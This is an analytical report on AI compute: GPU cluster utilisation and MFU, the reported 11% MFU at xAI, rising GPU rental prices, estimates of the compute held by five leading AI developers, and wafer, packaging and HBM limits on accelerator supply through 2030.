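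The most detailed recent measurements come from universities. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* covers 756 GPUs over 31 days in February and March 2026. In jobs that lasted at least two hours, the GPUs were active 61% of the time. They had a program loaded but almost no activity for 15%, and no program loaded for the other 24%, for example while a job downloaded a model. The cluster's GPUs used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at their maximum rated power. This figure doesn't measure useful work, because a GPU with a program loaded uses a lot of power even when it is doing nothing.

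At the high end, *Kant* (2025) reports that about 93% of the GPUs in one inference cluster had jobs. The cluster had at most a few hundred GPUs, and demand was close to its capacity throughout. The 93% figure measures occupancy, so the chips could still have had a low MFU.

Interactive research is at the other extreme, with very low GPU use. *NotebookOS* (2025) studied notebooks, in which a researcher writes a few lines of code, runs them and thinks about the result. By the end of a three-month period, only about 15% of reserved GPUs were in active use. Nearly 70% of GPUs were idle for the whole session a user had reserved them for.

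Clusters also waste GPUs on jobs that receive them but never become ready to run, a step that includes downloading and starting the software. In Alibaba's 2026 data, this happened in about 53% of 40 million execution records. That percentage counts attempts, not GPU time, and an attempt that fails after a minute wastes little. But in a simulation that replayed the data, such jobs held 44% of the cluster's GPUs.

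None of these studies gives the occupancy of a hyperscaler's or frontier developer's whole fleet, so the 0.70 used to illustrate the useful-compute formula remains an assumption. It falls between the academic results and the figure for the well-filled inference cluster, about where one would expect a mixture of research and commercial work.

### The TechInsights unit error

An older claim about idle cloud GPUs comes from the research firm TechInsights. Its *Huge accelerator capacity headlines do not compute* estimated that in 2023, cloud providers used 878,000 accelerators to deliver 7 million GPU-hours worth $5.8 billion. That is about eight hours of use per accelerator for the year, at about $830 an hour. At the time, an H100 cost about $12 an hour on Amazon's cloud and as little as $2.23 at CoreWeave, according to Data Center Dynamics.

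TechInsights almost certainly meant 7 billion GPU-hours, not 7 million. That would put the price at $0.83 an hour, which is plausible for a mix that includes many older and smaller chips, and each accelerator would be in use for about 7,970 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 91%. The error is in the original article, and Data Center Dynamics repeated it.

The corrected 91% doesn't show that the chips were busy either. TechInsights worked backwards from sales to find the minimum number of accelerators that could have delivered them, and says this is not the providers' actual capacity. Dividing hours sold by that minimum is bound to give a high percentage.

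TechInsights also used Amazon's potential H100 revenue to argue that utilisation was low, but the argument shows only that Amazon did not rent out every H100 at full price all year. Amazon said that it housed H100s in clusters of 20,000 and offered them in three regions. Assuming one cluster per region, renting all 60,000 at list price for a year would bring in $6.5 billion, or 8% of Amazon's cloud revenue in 2023. TechInsights considered this implausible for a product that had been on sale for only three months. However, the product couldn't have earned a full year's revenue in that time, large customers rarely pay list price, and Amazon uses some of its chips itself.

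### The 11% at xAI

In spring 2026, The Information reported that xAI had recently achieved an MFU of about 11% on a fleet of around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. Its source had seen the number in an internal memo, which Business Insider had reported first. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that 11% was extremely low, but that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%.

With an MFU of 11%, all 550,000 of xAI's GPUs could have been running, each at 11% of its peak speed. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, misinterpreted the figure as meaning that only about 60,000 of them were in use.

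Mujtaba also gives 43% for Meta and 46% for Google, without citing a source. *Sztuczna inteligencja marnuje miliardy. Wąskie gardła hamują rozwój* (benchmark.pl) gives 40% to 46% for both. These figures may be old results for single training runs, since Meta reported up to 43% for Llama 3.1 and Google reported about 46% for PaLM in 2022. If so, they don't show how well either company uses its current fleet, and comparing them with xAI's 11% is unfair.

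It also isn't clear which chips the 11% covers. The Information attributes the low figure partly to researchers stopping to study their results between bursts of training. This would leave chips without a job, so the figure may be an average over the whole fleet. For example, 40% occupancy and 28% MFU within jobs would together give 11%. If the figure covers only chips with jobs, xAI's software was performing much worse than 28% MFU.

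xAI has since rented much of its capacity to competitors. Anthropic agreed to take all of the Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Google signed for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026, as reported in Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Chips that one developer uses badly can therefore end up with others that have more work for them, though in this case it took months and very large contracts.

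### Why busy chips run slowly

Suppose the arithmetic in a training step takes ten seconds at an MFU of 50%. If the chips then spend three seconds exchanging results and doing no arithmetic, the MFU falls to 38%. Engineers try to make the chips do both at once, but a larger cluster is more likely to contain a slow chip that holds up all the others. Mujtaba reports that the problem is minor with 1,000 to 10,000 GPUs and serious with hundreds of thousands.

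Chips also wait for data from outside the GPU. In the university cluster with 756 GPUs, 48% of the idle periods within jobs came just after a transfer between a GPU and the rest of its server. Another 17% followed network traffic such as reading files, and only 2% followed communication over NVLink. Frontier developers' clusters probably have a different pattern, since they run much larger jobs and the university had only 32 H100 and B200 GPUs.

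Slow memory is the main limit on MFU in inference, but demand also varies from second to second. When the same researchers replayed records of requests to services from OpenAI, Qwen and Microsoft's Azure, GPUs that were loaded but inactive accounted for 7% to 65% of the energy used. The replays kept the number of GPUs fixed, but a real service may be able to switch some to other work when demand falls.

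Reinforcement learning combines the difficulties of training and inference. The model first writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Writing the attempts is inference, and a few long answers can leave most of the chips nearly idle until those answers are finished. If a developer's chips spend 70% of their time writing at an MFU of 5% and 30% training at 40%, the overall MFU is only 15.5%. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News suggested reinforcement learning as the reason for xAI's 11%. The calculation above shows that this is possible, but there is no public evidence for it.

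Even if individual GPUs rarely fail, a large training run can lose much of its time to failures. If each GPU fails once in five years on average, a run on 10,000 GPUs is interrupted about 5.5 times a day. Each interruption destroys the work done since the developer last saved a copy of the model. If the developer saves a copy every hour and restarting takes 20 minutes, each failure wastes an average of 50 minutes, which adds up to 19% of the day. Saving every ten minutes would halve the loss if saving took no time.

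Nvidia says failures, restarts and misconfigured racks waste about 10% of a data centre's power, according to TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*. Nvidia made the claim alongside Vertiv, its partner in designing new data centres, and both companies sell data-centre equipment.

### Why running chips have no job

Many owners buy enough chips for their busiest hour. If a service needs 1,000 GPUs in the early evening and 500 on average, its occupancy can't exceed 50% unless the owner finds other work for the idle ones. Adding 200 spares to cover failures lowers that limit to 42%. Cast AI's clusters show large swings within a day and between weekdays and weekends, which fits this explanation. TechInsights makes the same point about cloud providers, whose customers expect to get more machines without notice. Amazon and Google offer advance booking or scheduling to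 spread demand.

In research, GPUs sit idle partly because people need time to examine one experiment before they can design the next, and may keep their GPUs in the meantime. Researchers are also poor at predicting how long a job will take, so even a good scheduler can't plan well. In the Princeton cluster, only about 20% of requested times were within a factor of two of the actual time, and 34% of jobs ran until their limit.

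Hoarding makes this worse. Cast AI says companies keep GPUs they don't need because replacements take a long time to arrive and they may not get the same ones back. This is sensible for each company, but it makes GPUs scarcer, which gives other companies a reason to hoard too. Hoarding also happens within companies. According to benchmark.pl's account of The Information's reporting, some researchers inflate their usage figures so that another team won't take their GPUs. This is easy to do if managers look at nvidia-smi, since a trivial program can produce a reading of 100%.

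Some chips sit idle because they are scattered across partly filled servers, while waiting jobs need empty ones. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026) simulated a busy cluster using records of real jobs. More than 90% of the jobs stuck in the queue needed over 30 completely empty servers with eight GPUs each. The cluster had enough idle GPUs in total, but only 20 to 30 servers were empty. GPU utilisation stayed between 80% and 90% under existing scheduling methods. A new method that moved running jobs to clear whole servers reduced the time that jobs were blocked to about ten minutes in a 90-minute period.

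### Rental prices as a test for a glut

If owners had many idle chips to rent out, they would cut prices to fill them, but prices have risen. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, published in May 2026, reports that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year, probably because of growing demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. Before late 2025, most observers had expected H100 and H200 rents to fall as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open until August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

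Several later sources report price increases. IntuitionLabs gives SemiAnalysis's prices for one-year contracts. *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, from the Taiwanese newspaper udn (聯合新聞網), gives figures from the data firm Silicon Data. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* lists the new rates at Nebius, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs.

| Price per GPU-hour | Earlier | Later | Increase |
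|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | 38% |
| H100, market rate (Silicon Data) | just under $2, early 2026 | nearly $3, August 2026 | about 50% |
| B200, market rate (Silicon Data) | just under $5, early 2026 | $5.50–5.80, August 2026 | at least 10–16% |
| H100, Nebius list price | $3.85, September 2026 | $4.50, October 2026 | 17% |
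| B300, Nebius list price | $7.85, September 2026 | $9.50, October 2026 | 21% |

The largest reported increases in rental prices come from Ornn Data figures shared by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that from January to late October, rental prices rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The Russian site iXBT, describing the same data, reports increases of 143%, 111% and 54%, respectively.

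The B200 figures are hard to reconcile with the other prices. A 120% rise from just under $5 in January would put the B200 at about $11, well above Nebius' list price of $8.50. Ornn may be tracking a small, volatile part of the market. Its H100 and B200 prices fell by about 23% in the first quarter before recovering, while SemiAnalysis' one-year contract price was rising. All the sources show an overall increase, but the evidence for a 30% to 50% rise for the H100 is much stronger than the evidence for a doubling or more for newer chips.

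Actual bills have probably risen less than market prices because many customers signed fixed-price contracts in the past two years and pay less than the current rate. In China, one provider raised its price in October to about 14.6 yuan (roughly $2) per H100-hour for a five-year contract, although local price indices had been flat for four trading days, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. Google pays xAI far more: $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour, which is more than Nebius charges for a B300. The price may include more than the GPUs, but it suggests Google could not easily find so many chips elsewhere.

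Rising rents are strong evidence against a surplus of chips available to rent, but much weaker evidence of how heavily customers use the chips they have already rented. Hoarding can raise prices, though high prices also make hoarding more expensive. An unused H100 rented at $2.35 an hour costs more than $20,000 a year.

### What software could recover

Jobs that do nothing hold the capacity that is easiest to recover. In the Alibaba simulation, a scheduler that predicted which jobs would become ready, and started those first, reduced the share of GPUs held by failed jobs from 44% to 27%. This was 65% of the reduction that perfect predictions would have achieved, so even with perfect predictions, failed jobs would have held about 18% of the GPUs. In the Princeton cluster, jobs that never used their GPUs took up only 2.8% of reserved GPU time, so an owner would gain much less there.

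Sharing each GPU between several jobs could recover more capacity, if the jobs' data fit into its memory together. Only about 5% of the Princeton cluster's single-GPU jobs ever filled 75% of the GPU's memory. Commercial inference also leaves memory unused. *Harvest* (2026) cites average memory use of 43% in one cloud provider's inference cluster and 42% at ByteDance, where sharing raised it to 48%. Large models leave less space for a second job, however, and the paper also cites a cluster for developing language models in which half the GPUs used more than 75% of their memory.

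Companies report sizeable gains from better scheduling. Runway, which makes AI video software, raised GPU utilisation by more than 20 percentage points with a system that decides when each job may start, according to *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*. Cast AI says its customer ALLEN Digital saved 20% by sharing GPUs between models and 30% to 40% after further consolidation. Cast AI chose this example to promote its product, and the customer ran seven models for an education service, a much easier case than a frontier model spread over a whole rack.

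Other unused capacity has a purpose. In the execution-idle study, slowing GPUs down during quiet moments and concentrating requests on fewer of them both saved energy but made replies substantially slower. A company could use the capacity it reserves for evening demand to run training jobs at night, provided it can interrupt them when users return and the jobs can run on whichever chips are free.

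The best-scheduled clusters suggest a practical limit of 80% to 93% for occupancy. If the world's average is 70%, raising it to 85% would recover half of the unassigned time and increase useful compute by about a fifth. Owners probably need much of the other half as a reserve for peaks, failures and large jobs. Software could also greatly help a developer with an MFU of 11%, and xAI's own target is 50%. For developers already at about 40%, most of the remaining gap comes from memory and communication limits, which scheduling software can't remove.

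## How much compute the leading AI developers use

A frontier developer could use chips that are already in use for other work, such as selecting advertisements for Instagram or running a cloud customer's image generator, if their owners agreed to rent them out. As long as others hold much of the world's compute, the leading developers can increase their own compute faster than the total supply grows. How long they can do this depends on the share they already have.

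The best public estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026). They cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI, which SpaceX has since bought and renamed SpaceXAI. Epoch AI counts the chips each developer can use for research, training and inference, whoever owns them. It does not adjust for low utilisation, so xAI's chips count in full despite the reported MFU of 11%.

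### From gigawatts to chips at OpenAI

OpenAI has disclosed its capacity only as electrical power, 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to a number of chips using the power each type needs. An H100 needs 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's power, and a GB200 needs 1,833. Other IT equipment adds 14%, bringing the totals to 1,453 and 2,090 watts per chip.

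The mix of chips is an assumption. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia GPUs on long contracts, so Epoch AI supposes that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling at the time. That gives about 1.48 Hopper GPUs for every Blackwell. The average GPU then needs about 1,710 watts and is worth 1.62 H100e:

1.9 GW ÷ 1,710 W ≈ 1.11 million GPUs

1.11 million × 1.62 ≈ 1.8 million H100e

Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million H100e, partly because it includes some older A100s. It also allows a 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power, in which case the total could be little more than 1 million. The mix of GPUs affects the estimate about as much. 1.9 GW would power 1.3 million H100e if all the GPUs were Hoppers and 2.3 million if they were all GB200s.

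OpenAI's spending provides a separate check on the estimate from power. Epoch AI used the reported cloud bills of $6.8 billion for 2024 and $16.3 billion for 2025 to estimate the rate of spending at the end of each year, then divided that rate by the price of a GPU-hour. This gave 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, very close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000 H100e.

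Neither method is likely to include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. These could add up to about 25%.

### Estimates for all five

| Developer | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% range, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Disclosed power |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
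| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| xAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Known data centres |

To get the ranges, Epoch AI runs each calculation many times with different plausible inputs and drops the highest and lowest 5% of results. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most compute.

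The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is the 1.4 GW figure in OpenAI's internal memo. OpenAI wrote the memo for its investors and had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI assumes that about half of that power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with 980 for the remaining Nvidia and Google chips. Raising the assumed Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the compute estimate by only 15%.

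Anthropic's spending fits the memo's power figures less well. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, about 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo puts its power at nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* later reported compute and infrastructure spending of $7.3 billion for the year, which narrows the gap only slightly. The gap may exist because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year and because Trainium chips are cheap to rent. Data-centre evidence also supports a total above 1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, alone held 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google.

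xAI is the easiest to count because SpaceX has published details of its two sites in Memphis. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell GPUs, and Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s. Together they come to 554,000 H100e, and rented chips add roughly 60,000. Epoch AI's documentation has a slightly higher total of 635,000, which allows for the chance that more of Colossus 2 was already running.

### Why the Google and Meta figures are guesses

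Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. But the cloud half includes businesses' use of DeepMind's Gemini models, and the other half includes search, advertising and maps. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

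3.4 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Google has disclosed neither percentage. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of all Google's compute, which is hard to reconcile with the even split. Training would use most of the internal half, and Gemini's consumer products could use the rest, leaving nothing for advertising or search. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's overall share could be between one-third and two-thirds.

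Meta's AI lab competes for compute with recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, and Epoch AI attributes 52% of this to the AI lab, though it calls its own range "vibe-sy". Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business". This is weak evidence for a smaller AI lab share, because the core business also includes spending unrelated to AI. If 70% of capital spending went to AI and 51% to the core business, recommenders would account for only 30% of the AI spending. Meta also spent heavily on hiring AI researchers later in the year, so the split may have changed by December.

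### The share of running compute

The five estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the 16 million running worldwide if the deployment lag is one quarter, or 51% of the 12 million running if it is two. But a two-quarter lag would also mean that Google and Meta had fewer chips running, which lowers the five developers' total to about 5.6 million, or 47%.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* concluded in May that the five leading developers probably used under half of the world's AI compute, and the September estimates support this. A central estimate of their share is around 44%, assuming a world total of 14 million H100e. The conclusion isn't certain, because the share would be about 52% if there is a two-quarter lag and DeepMind uses two-thirds of Google's compute.

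The share had been smaller a year before. The five developers' compute grew about 4.2 times during 2025, while the world's stock tripled.

Much of the remaining compute goes to recommenders, smaller language-model developers, and models for images, biology and robotics. Whether a frontier developer could rent this compute depends on how much it earns in its current use. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's recommenders, for example, used about 0.8 million H100e. At $2.35 an hour, the price of a one-year H100 contract in March 2026, renting out those chips would bring in about $17 billion a year. Meta's advertising revenue is over $200 billion a year, so losing even 9% of it would cost Meta more than it would gain in rent. Meta is therefore unlikely to give up most of these chips at near current prices, though Epoch AI thinks Meta may start selling some cloud capacity.

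### Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1

xAI was in a different position in 2026. In announcing the lease on 6 May, Anthropic said the whole of Colossus 1 would give it more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. Epoch AI puts this at about 280,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. On the same day Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for its programming tool, Claude Code, on most paid plans, so it clearly had customers waiting.

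SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 because it had already moved its own training to Colossus 2, according to The Insider's *Anthropic договорилась о сделке со SpaceX Илона Маска*, which cites Reuters. By mid-2026 the two sites together had about 1.4 million H100 equivalents. Without Colossus 1, xAI would still have had around 1.1 million, much more than at the end of 2025.

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, according to SpaceX's share prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The total is nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Dividing the monthly fee by the capacity of Colossus 1 alone gives about $6 per H100e-hour, but the fee also covers an undisclosed part of Colossus 2. Google's later lease from SpaceX costs about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that rate, $1.25 billion a month would rent about 380,000 H100e, equal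 to Colossus 1 plus another 100,000 at Colossus 2.

Anthropic and SpaceX have since enlarged the deal several times. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports a spending ceiling of $120.5 billion and a monthly fee of about $3.1 billion once all the capacity arrives. Anthropic expects that to happen in December 2026. At the rate Google pays, the monthly fee would rent about 940,000 H100e. Together with Google's lease, that would be more than half of the capacity Epoch AI expects the two Colossus sites to have in early 2027. SpaceX would then be giving up capacity that its own AI developer could have used, rather than just an older site.

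Few other large blocks of compute can change hands this quickly. Cloud contracts often last five years and can be hard to exit. In September, Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and about 80% of that spending either cannot be cancelled or is owed regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. By contrast, either side can leave the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could also lose this capacity quickly.

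### How fast a share can grow

If developers' compute grows by a factor of d each year and the world's by w, their share after t years is:

**share = starting share × (d ÷ w)^t**

Epoch AI's illustration in May gave OpenAI and Anthropic 20% of the total between them. It had them quadruple their compute each year while the world's merely tripled:

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^2.5 ≈ 41%

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^5 ≈ 84%

The two companies' share of running compute doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in just under five. The starting point still looks right, because the September estimates put that share at 18% to 24% at the end of 2025, depending on the lag.

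*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on Epoch AI's data, says the total 8-bit compute of all AI chips sold grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year and OpenAI's by a factor of 3. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

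The result also depends heavily on how much compute each dollar buys. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, spending growth of 4 and 3 times would mean compute growth of 5.2 and 3.9 times. But GPU rents rose during 2026, so developers may not have received that improvement. The table starts from a 20% share at the end of 2025, divided between the two companies according to Epoch AI's estimates.

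| Assumptions | World growth per year | Share reaches 40% | Share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's illustration, both developers at 4× | 3× | Mid-2028 | Late 2030 |
| Latest spending growth, same compute per dollar | 2.6× | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Latest spending growth, 30% more compute per dollar each year | 2.6× | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Latest spending growth, same compute per dollar, faster world growth | 3× | Spring 2030 | 2033 |

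If a dollar buys the same amount of compute each year, the new rates barely change the first date, because OpenAI's slower growth offsets the slower growth of the world total. If compute gets cheaper, both dates come more than a year earlier. The actual trend is probably between these two cases, because new chips offer more compute per dollar but their owners have been able to charge more for them.

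Faster growth in the world's computing capacity would push the dates back. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the five hyperscalers' capital spending at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 118% in a year. Epoch AI's illustration assumed growth of about 70%. Some of the extra money pays for buildings and higher prices, but if it raises the growth in world capacity from 2.6 to 3 times a year, OpenAI's share stops rising and only Anthropic's continues to grow.

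Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects two companies to control most of the world's usable compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects them to take half of new capacity by the end of 2027 and argues that new chips are so much faster that these additions will outweigh everything installed before. But taking half of each year's additions cannot raise their share of the total above half, so his forecast requires them to take well over half of the new chips in 2028.

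Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. The share held by other large users is a firmer limit on OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind, Meta's lab and xAI together had about 23% of running compute at the end of 2025. If they only keep that share, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot exceed about 77%, even if nobody else used any. Growth in the two companies' compute would have to slow towards the growth rate of the world's total before they reached the 80% in the illustration, unless their largest competitors lost share or, like xAI, rented them more of their chips.

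## What limits the supply of accelerators to 2030

An accelerator needs logic wafers for its processor dies, advanced packaging to join the parts, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Output can't exceed what the scarcest of these allows:

**accelerators made = the smallest result of (supply of an input ÷ amount needed per accelerator)**

The finished chip then needs a data center with electricity, and every stage needs funding. A projection should therefore calculate how many accelerators each input allows each year and use the lowest number.

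The tightest limit has changed since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the first major bottleneck. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded quickly, and by the end of 2025 the four companies were using 84% of its capacity. Meanwhile, their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. By then, Microsoft was complaining that it lacked powered buildings rather than chips.

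US export controls caused part of the change in memory supply. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM in December 2024, just before the controls cut them off, and the controls then left more HBM for American designers. A forecast based only on factory capacity would have missed these effects.

### Advanced logic wafers

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into processor chips. Engineers name each generation of the manufacturing process in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced about 445,000 wafers at 3 nm and 640,000 at 5 nm in the last quarter of 2025. The four designers' AI chips used only about 10% of advanced logic wafers that year. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and other products, so an AI company could get more wafers by outbidding Apple or Qualcomm.

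Nvidia will find it harder to outbid other customers for wafers with Rubin, which moves it from the 5 nm family to 3 nm. A wafer holds roughly 60 dies of the largest size. If 65% of the dies work (Epoch AI's usual range is 50% to 85%) and each GPU uses two, one wafer yields about 19 GPUs. Ten million Rubin GPUs would then need around 540,000 wafers, or 30% of a year's 3 nm output at the late-2025 rate.

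TSMC doesn't usually add much capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but it is doing so for 3 nm. Chief executive C.C. Wei said in October that demand had exceeded expectations, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. One new 3 nm factory in Tainan should start mass production in the first half of 2027, another in the first half of 2028, and one in Japan in 2028. TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, which is quicker than building new factories. Arizona's second factory should start in the third quarter of 2027, but sources disagree on its process. NOWnews lists it under 3 nm, while Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) says it will use 2 nm.

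Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) puts TSMC's 2026 capital spending at $60 billion to $64 billion and says that 2 nm capacity should more than double in 2027. Elon Musk is aiming for volume production at his planned Terafab factory in the second half of 2028, but he calls that date very uncertain, so a projection for 2028 should leave the factory out.

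### CoWoS packaging

Packaging capacity has grown faster than any other input. The figures below are analysts' estimates, because TSMC doesn't publish its own.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 |
| 2027 | 200,000–227,000 |

Chen (2026) reports the lower number for 2027 in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, based on market talk from July. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives the higher number as a target, citing industry estimates reported by TrendForce. Both numbers imply that TSMC will roughly double its CoWoS capacity in a year, after expanding it by about 50% in 2026.

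The machines for a new packaging line used to arrive in three to six months. They now take up to eight months, or longer according to Chen, so an order that TSMC places in mid-2027 will add almost nothing to that year's output. TSMC has also had trouble forecasting its needs. By July, the equipment it expected to need for the year had risen to 1.9 times the original estimate.

Longer testing offsets some of the gain. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. But TSMC is getting some outside help. GlobalFoundries will make interposers (the silicon layer that connects the dies to the memory) from 2028, and Amazon plans to use an Intel packaging method for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027.

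### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is in the shortest supply of the three components in 2026. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it by stacking ordinary memory (DRAM) dies and connecting them vertically. They could otherwise use the same wafers to make memory for phones and PCs.

DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory research site, estimates that HBM will use 22% of the three companies' DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but supply only 9% of their DRAM bits. At those shares, a bit of HBM takes almost three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, though TrendForce (2025) gives a ratio of four. HBM's share of wafers should rise to 30% by the end of 2027, so much of its growth will use wafers that would otherwise go to other memory.

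In October 2025, SK Hynix expected HBM supply to remain tight through 2027 (Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix*, 2025). A year later, it expected the memory shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). The company said its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029 and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply.

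SK Hynix has a strong financial interest in predicting a long shortage. Its operating margin reached 80% in the third quarter of 2026, and customers who expect four more years of shortage are more likely to sign five-year contracts. But its contracts cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), and they include deposits. That is good evidence of a shortage for the next two years. The prediction for 2029 and 2030 depends on demand that customers haven't yet committed to, and on new factories taking as long as SK Hynix expects.

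TrendForce forecasts that HBM shipments, measured in bits, will grow by 50% to 60% in 2027. That rate can't last long without many more DRAM factories. If HBM bits grew 55% a year from 2027 to 2030 while total DRAM bits grew 25% a year, about the rate SK Hynix expects for demand in 2027, HBM would rise from 13% of all DRAM bits to 25%. Each HBM bit takes nearly three times as much wafer area as a bit of other DRAM, so HBM would need almost half of all DRAM wafers. Phone and PC makers would have to give up much of their supply, and they would bid against AI companies to keep it.

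### From a year's memory to a number of GPUs

TrendForce (2025), citing Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, put world DRAM capacity for 2026 at 40 exabytes, or 40 billion gigabytes. A GB300-class GPU carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. When a package fails, its memory is lost too, so the example assumes that 95% of packages work.

40 billion GB × 9% = 3.6 billion GB of HBM

3.6 billion GB × 0.95 ÷ 288 GB ≈ 11.9 million GPUs

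11.9 million × 2.5 ≈ 30 million H100e

Extending the sales trend gives about 33 million H100e for 2026, so the two methods agree well. This is partly luck, because DRAMeXchange's 9% is a share for the end of the year, and the real mix of chips includes Trainium, which uses more memory per H100e than a GB300, and Rubin, which uses much less.

Applying the same method to 2027 also requires a packaging limit. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports that the research firm DIGITIMES expects shipments of 26 million high-end accelerators, 85.8% of them packaged by TSMC, and demand for 2.165 million of TSMC's CoWoS wafers. That is about 10.3 accelerators per wafer. If TSMC's monthly capacity rises steadily over the year from 106,000 wafers to between 200,000 and 227,000, it can process 1.8 to 2.0 million wafers, somewhat fewer than the demand DIGITIMES expects.

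| Limit in 2027 | Supply | Accelerators (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, 288 GB per chip | 5.4–5.8 billion GB | 18–19 |
| Packaging, including 3.7 million chips packaged elsewhere | 1.8–2.0 million TSMC wafers | 23–24 |
| HBM, 192 GB per chip | 5.4–5.8 billion GB | 27–29 |

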